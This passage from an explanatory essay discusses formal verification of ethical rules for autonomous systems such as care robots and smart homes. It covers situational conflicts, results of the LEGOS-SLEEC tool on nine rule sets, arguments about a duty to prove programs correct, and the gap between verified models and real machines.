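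Whether the repaired rules still conflict depends on the definition of conflict. Calinescu and colleagues define a conflict as a pair of rules that no version of the agent could always obey. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter test. Rules have a "situational conflict" if an agent that has not yet broken a rule can reach a situation where it will inevitably break one. The repaired rules still conflict under this test.

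The repair also fails to let a fire override the user's refusal at once, which is probably what people want. Calinescu and colleagues describe the working robot as giving the smoke alarm priority, but their revised rules do not include this. Adding "or the smoke alarm has sounded" to the circumstances in which R3 allows a call would write that priority into the rules.

An unconscious person cannot assent, so R3 also forbids the robot to call for help when that person needs it most. Calinescu and colleagues restrict the ban to responsive people, which requires the robot to be able to tell whether someone is responsive. A search for conflicts would not find the original problem, because R3 is consistent with itself. The tool finds it only if someone has specified that the robot must be able to call for help when a person is unresponsive.

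A robot can also break a good rule. In another example, the designers have accidentally made the robot delay its response to a fall while it is fetching ingredients. A model checker finds a run in which the robot takes five minutes to call for help, although the rule permits only four. The designers should change the robot here rather than the rule, unlike in the example of the unconscious person.

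### Results from nine rule sets

Feng and colleagues tested their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, on nine systems. For each, one or two technical stakeholders and between one and four non-technical ones wrote a set of rules, reviewed them by hand and agreed on them. The eight stakeholders who shared this work across the nine systems included engineers, a lawyer and an ethicist. The tool then looked for rules that conflict, rules that add nothing because others already imply them, and gaps that let an agent obey every rule and still do something the stakeholders had said they wanted to prevent. The table shows the problems that the stakeholders confirmed:

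| System | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundant rules | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| care robot | 39 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| forest protection | 15 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| cars giving way to emergency vehicles | 19 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| patient monitoring | 29 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| dressing robot | 31 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| factory robot | 20 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| hospital triage | 26 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| data protection checks | 26 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
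| driver attentiveness | 28 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| total | 233 | 20 | 8 | 38 |

The tool also found two cases in which the rules for driver attentiveness kept the system from doing something it was supposed to do. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 62 problems, but these figures add up to 68.) Each system took less than a minute to check.

This is better evidence than the smart home example that approval is not enough, because these teams had approved every rule. None of their rules conflicted with others every time it applied, perhaps because such mistakes are easy to see. The 20 remaining conflicts each involved two or three rules and arose only in particular circumstances. However, the stakeholders were co-authors of the paper and may have been more careful than most.

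Gaps were the most common problem. An agent with a gap in its rules could be proved compliant and still do what the stakeholders feared. But the tool can find a gap only if someone has listed the concern, so it shares the main limitation of checking chosen scenarios. It also does not check for every type of situational conflict, so a report that lists no conflicts does not guarantee that none exist.

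Consent is a common source of conflicts because people can change their minds. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies the same tool to a system that tracks a patient's vital signs outdoors. If the patient restricts their consent during tracking, one rule requires the system to stop and another requires it to continue. *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems* (Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) adds an "unless … until" clause that temporarily suspends a rule. A designer could use it to suspend tracking until the patient consents again, but someone would still have to decide that consent matters more than uninterrupted monitoring.

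### Is there a duty to prove programs correct?

Abramson and Pike urge ethicists to consider when programmers are morally obliged to use formal methods. They argue that computers differ from other products because they manipulate symbols according to exact rules. A proof can therefore give certainty about a program, under stated assumptions, whereas tests of an ordinary product give only probabilities. Software also lacks the safety margins of other engineering. A manufacturer can build a wing to withstand one and a half times the expected load, but changing a single 1 to a 0 in a program can reverse what it does.

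Abramson and Pike (2011) do not claim that engineers must always use formal proof. They argue that if proof is a best practice, engineers who don't use it are negligent or incompetent, but that it is too difficult or slow for most engineers to be a best practice yet. Experts had predicted for more than 20 years that lawsuits would force companies to adopt it, but this had not happened by 2011.

A duty to prove that an agent complies with its moral rules would achieve little without a duty to check the rules themselves. The smart home's residents would still have been in the fire even if its makers had proved that it applied double effect correctly. Abramson and Pike partly anticipate this problem. They think formal methods may be most valuable when developers are still deciding what a system should do, because writing a requirement formally makes people consider cases they had overlooked.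 The results for SLEEC rules support their view.

They also argue for publishing proofs so that others can check the assumptions. One of them examined the files behind a published theory of distributed computer protocols and found that three of its four basic assumptions were wrong and contradicted one another. Other researchers had cited the paper two or three dozen times without noticing. Any statement can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so a program that checked only the proof's steps would not have caught the mistake.

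Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected in 1979 that nobody would read proofs about software, because they are long and shallow. Abramson and Pike reply that computers can now check the steps, and that people do read and discuss the important parts. Their own example supports both sides, since the mistake was discovered only when someone needed to use the theory.

### The model and the machine

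The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers about a program he had "only proved … correct, not tried". The usual objection to formal verification is that it proves facts about a model, and the machine may behave differently.

Suppose the designers of the smart home correct its rules and prove that it turns on the lights and evacuates people in every fire. In the model, people can see whenever the lights are on. In a real fire, smoke could hide the exits, or the fire could cut off the power. A fire drill with artificial smoke might reveal such a problem, but checking more scenarios in the same model would not, because they would all rely on the same assumption.

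Abramson and Pike add that some of a proof's assumptions are only probably true. For example, a proof may show that an aircraft's computers work correctly as long as no more than a certain number of parts fail. If more parts fail on one flight in a million, the proof does not cover that flight, however rigorous it is.

Proofs can still be useful even though they concern models, as calculations about bridges and wings also do. But a wing's safety margin can absorb a small error in the model, and a program may have no such margin.

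Moral concepts widen the gap because they rarely correspond to a single sensor reading. Calinescu and colleagues point out that a person's consent may need renewing only every few days or weeks, while a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second, so developers have to choose how often the robot checks whether consent still holds. If it checks once a day and a user withdraws consent after breakfast, the robot may still have their consent on record for the rest of the day, and it would count as compliant in a proof based on that record.
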